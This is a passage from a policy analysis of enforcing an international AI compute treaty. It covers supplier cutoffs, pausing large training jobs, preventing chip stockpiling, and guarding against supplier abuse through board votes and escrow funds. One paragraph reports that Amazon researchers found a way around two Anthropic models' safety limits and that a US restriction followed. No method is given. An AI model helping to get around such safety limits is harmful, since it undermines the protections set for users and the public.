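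A total cut also uses up the suppliers' leverage. On day 67 the state still stood to lose deliveries, cloud access and model access if it kept the inspectors out. If it had already lost all three, it would have had less reason to open the building on day 120, unless it trusted the suppliers to restore its benefits quickly. It might also have turned to another supplier or left the treaty. Scher and colleagues try to prevent withdrawal by requiring twelve months' notice and making a departing state surrender or disable its large chip clusters. They admit such barriers are difficult in practice, as North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear treaty showed.

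Civilians would bear much of the harm. If "all compute" includes protected accounts, hospitals would lose tools they may depend on. Even if those accounts were exempt, schools and small firms would lose services over a decision they had no part in. Scher and colleagues ask governments to minimise harm to civilians and essential services, even when using force.

The two sides disagree less if the suppliers treat large training jobs separately from everyday use. They could pause large jobs at the first serious breach and leave other services running while the inspectors work. With a limit of 200 chips, a cloud job would need about 145 days to reach 10^24 operations. The pause would be easy to lift if the suspicion proved false. Baker and colleagues propose a similar precautionary pause for extreme cases, though they warn that it could be very expensive.

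This response is probably better than a total cut when a state refuses an inspection. It is weaker when the state already has a dangerous model, because running a model can take far fewer chips than training it. In that case, the urgent route should cover all unprotected use, and the suppliers may have to close even a protected account if someone is using it to cause harm.

### Stockpiling before a cut

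A state that expects a cut can prepare by ordering chips early, copying its data to another provider or bringing forward large computing jobs. Suppose it normally uses 2,500 of its 4,000 cloud chips. If it uses the full quota during the talks, it gains the equivalent of about eight days of normal use in two weeks. Over 150 days it gains 90, which would delay the effect of a later cut by months.

One safeguard is to limit the state's use during talks to its average over the previous 90 days, with exceptions for emergencies at protected institutions, such as a hospital that suddenly needs more capacity in an epidemic. The state should also be free to copy its own data, since the threat of losing patients' records or tax files would be much harsher than the cut.

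A patient government might start hoarding chips years before anyone suspects it, so the suppliers could deliver new chips only after inspectors have seen the previous quarter's chips installed and in use. They could also provide more of the compute through the cloud rather than as hardware. That would give them more leverage, but it would also make the state more dependent on them, so they might have to offer something in return.

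### Misuse by the supplier

The features that make a small cut believable also make it easy to abuse. A government that would never end the treaty over an unrelated trade dispute might still withhold a few training hours or delay a shipment because of one.

The American order of June 2026 against two Anthropic models was not a treaty measure, but it is a warning because it left any foreign government that lost access with no finding to examine or answer. According to the security website War on the Rocks, Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safety limits, and Amazon's chief executive told the US Treasury secretary. The restriction followed a 24-hour scramble. The government's concern may have been justified, but Anthropic said its letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern". ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports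 that the administration also asked OpenAI that month to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily.

In the example, a supplier can't start a suspension by itself. The secretariat or the board must publish the breach, the evidence and the restoration test, leaving out only details that would help someone repeat the violation. Baker and colleagues likewise recommend that several parties approve any enforcement when a monitoring system can also shut chips down. The four suppliers have four of the board's fifteen seats. If the accused state is excluded and everyone else takes part, a cut needs eight votes, so the suppliers would have to persuade at least four other governments.

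That protection can also block a justified cut if the state's friends vote as a bloc, as they might in a politically sensitive case. The fixed rule for late declarations avoids this problem because it needs no vote. The appeal panel could reverse a larger cut that the evidence doesn't support, but it couldn't impose one that the board had rejected.

The suppliers may also profit from a cut. When they withhold 600 H100s during a shortage, they can sell them to someone else or use them at home. Scher and colleagues put the cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so a quarter's delivery would be worth almost $19 million at that price. To remove this incentive, the suppliers could pay the value of everything they withhold into a fund that an independent trustee manages. The state would receive the money or newer chips once it complied, plus compensation if the panel found it had done nothing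 wrong.
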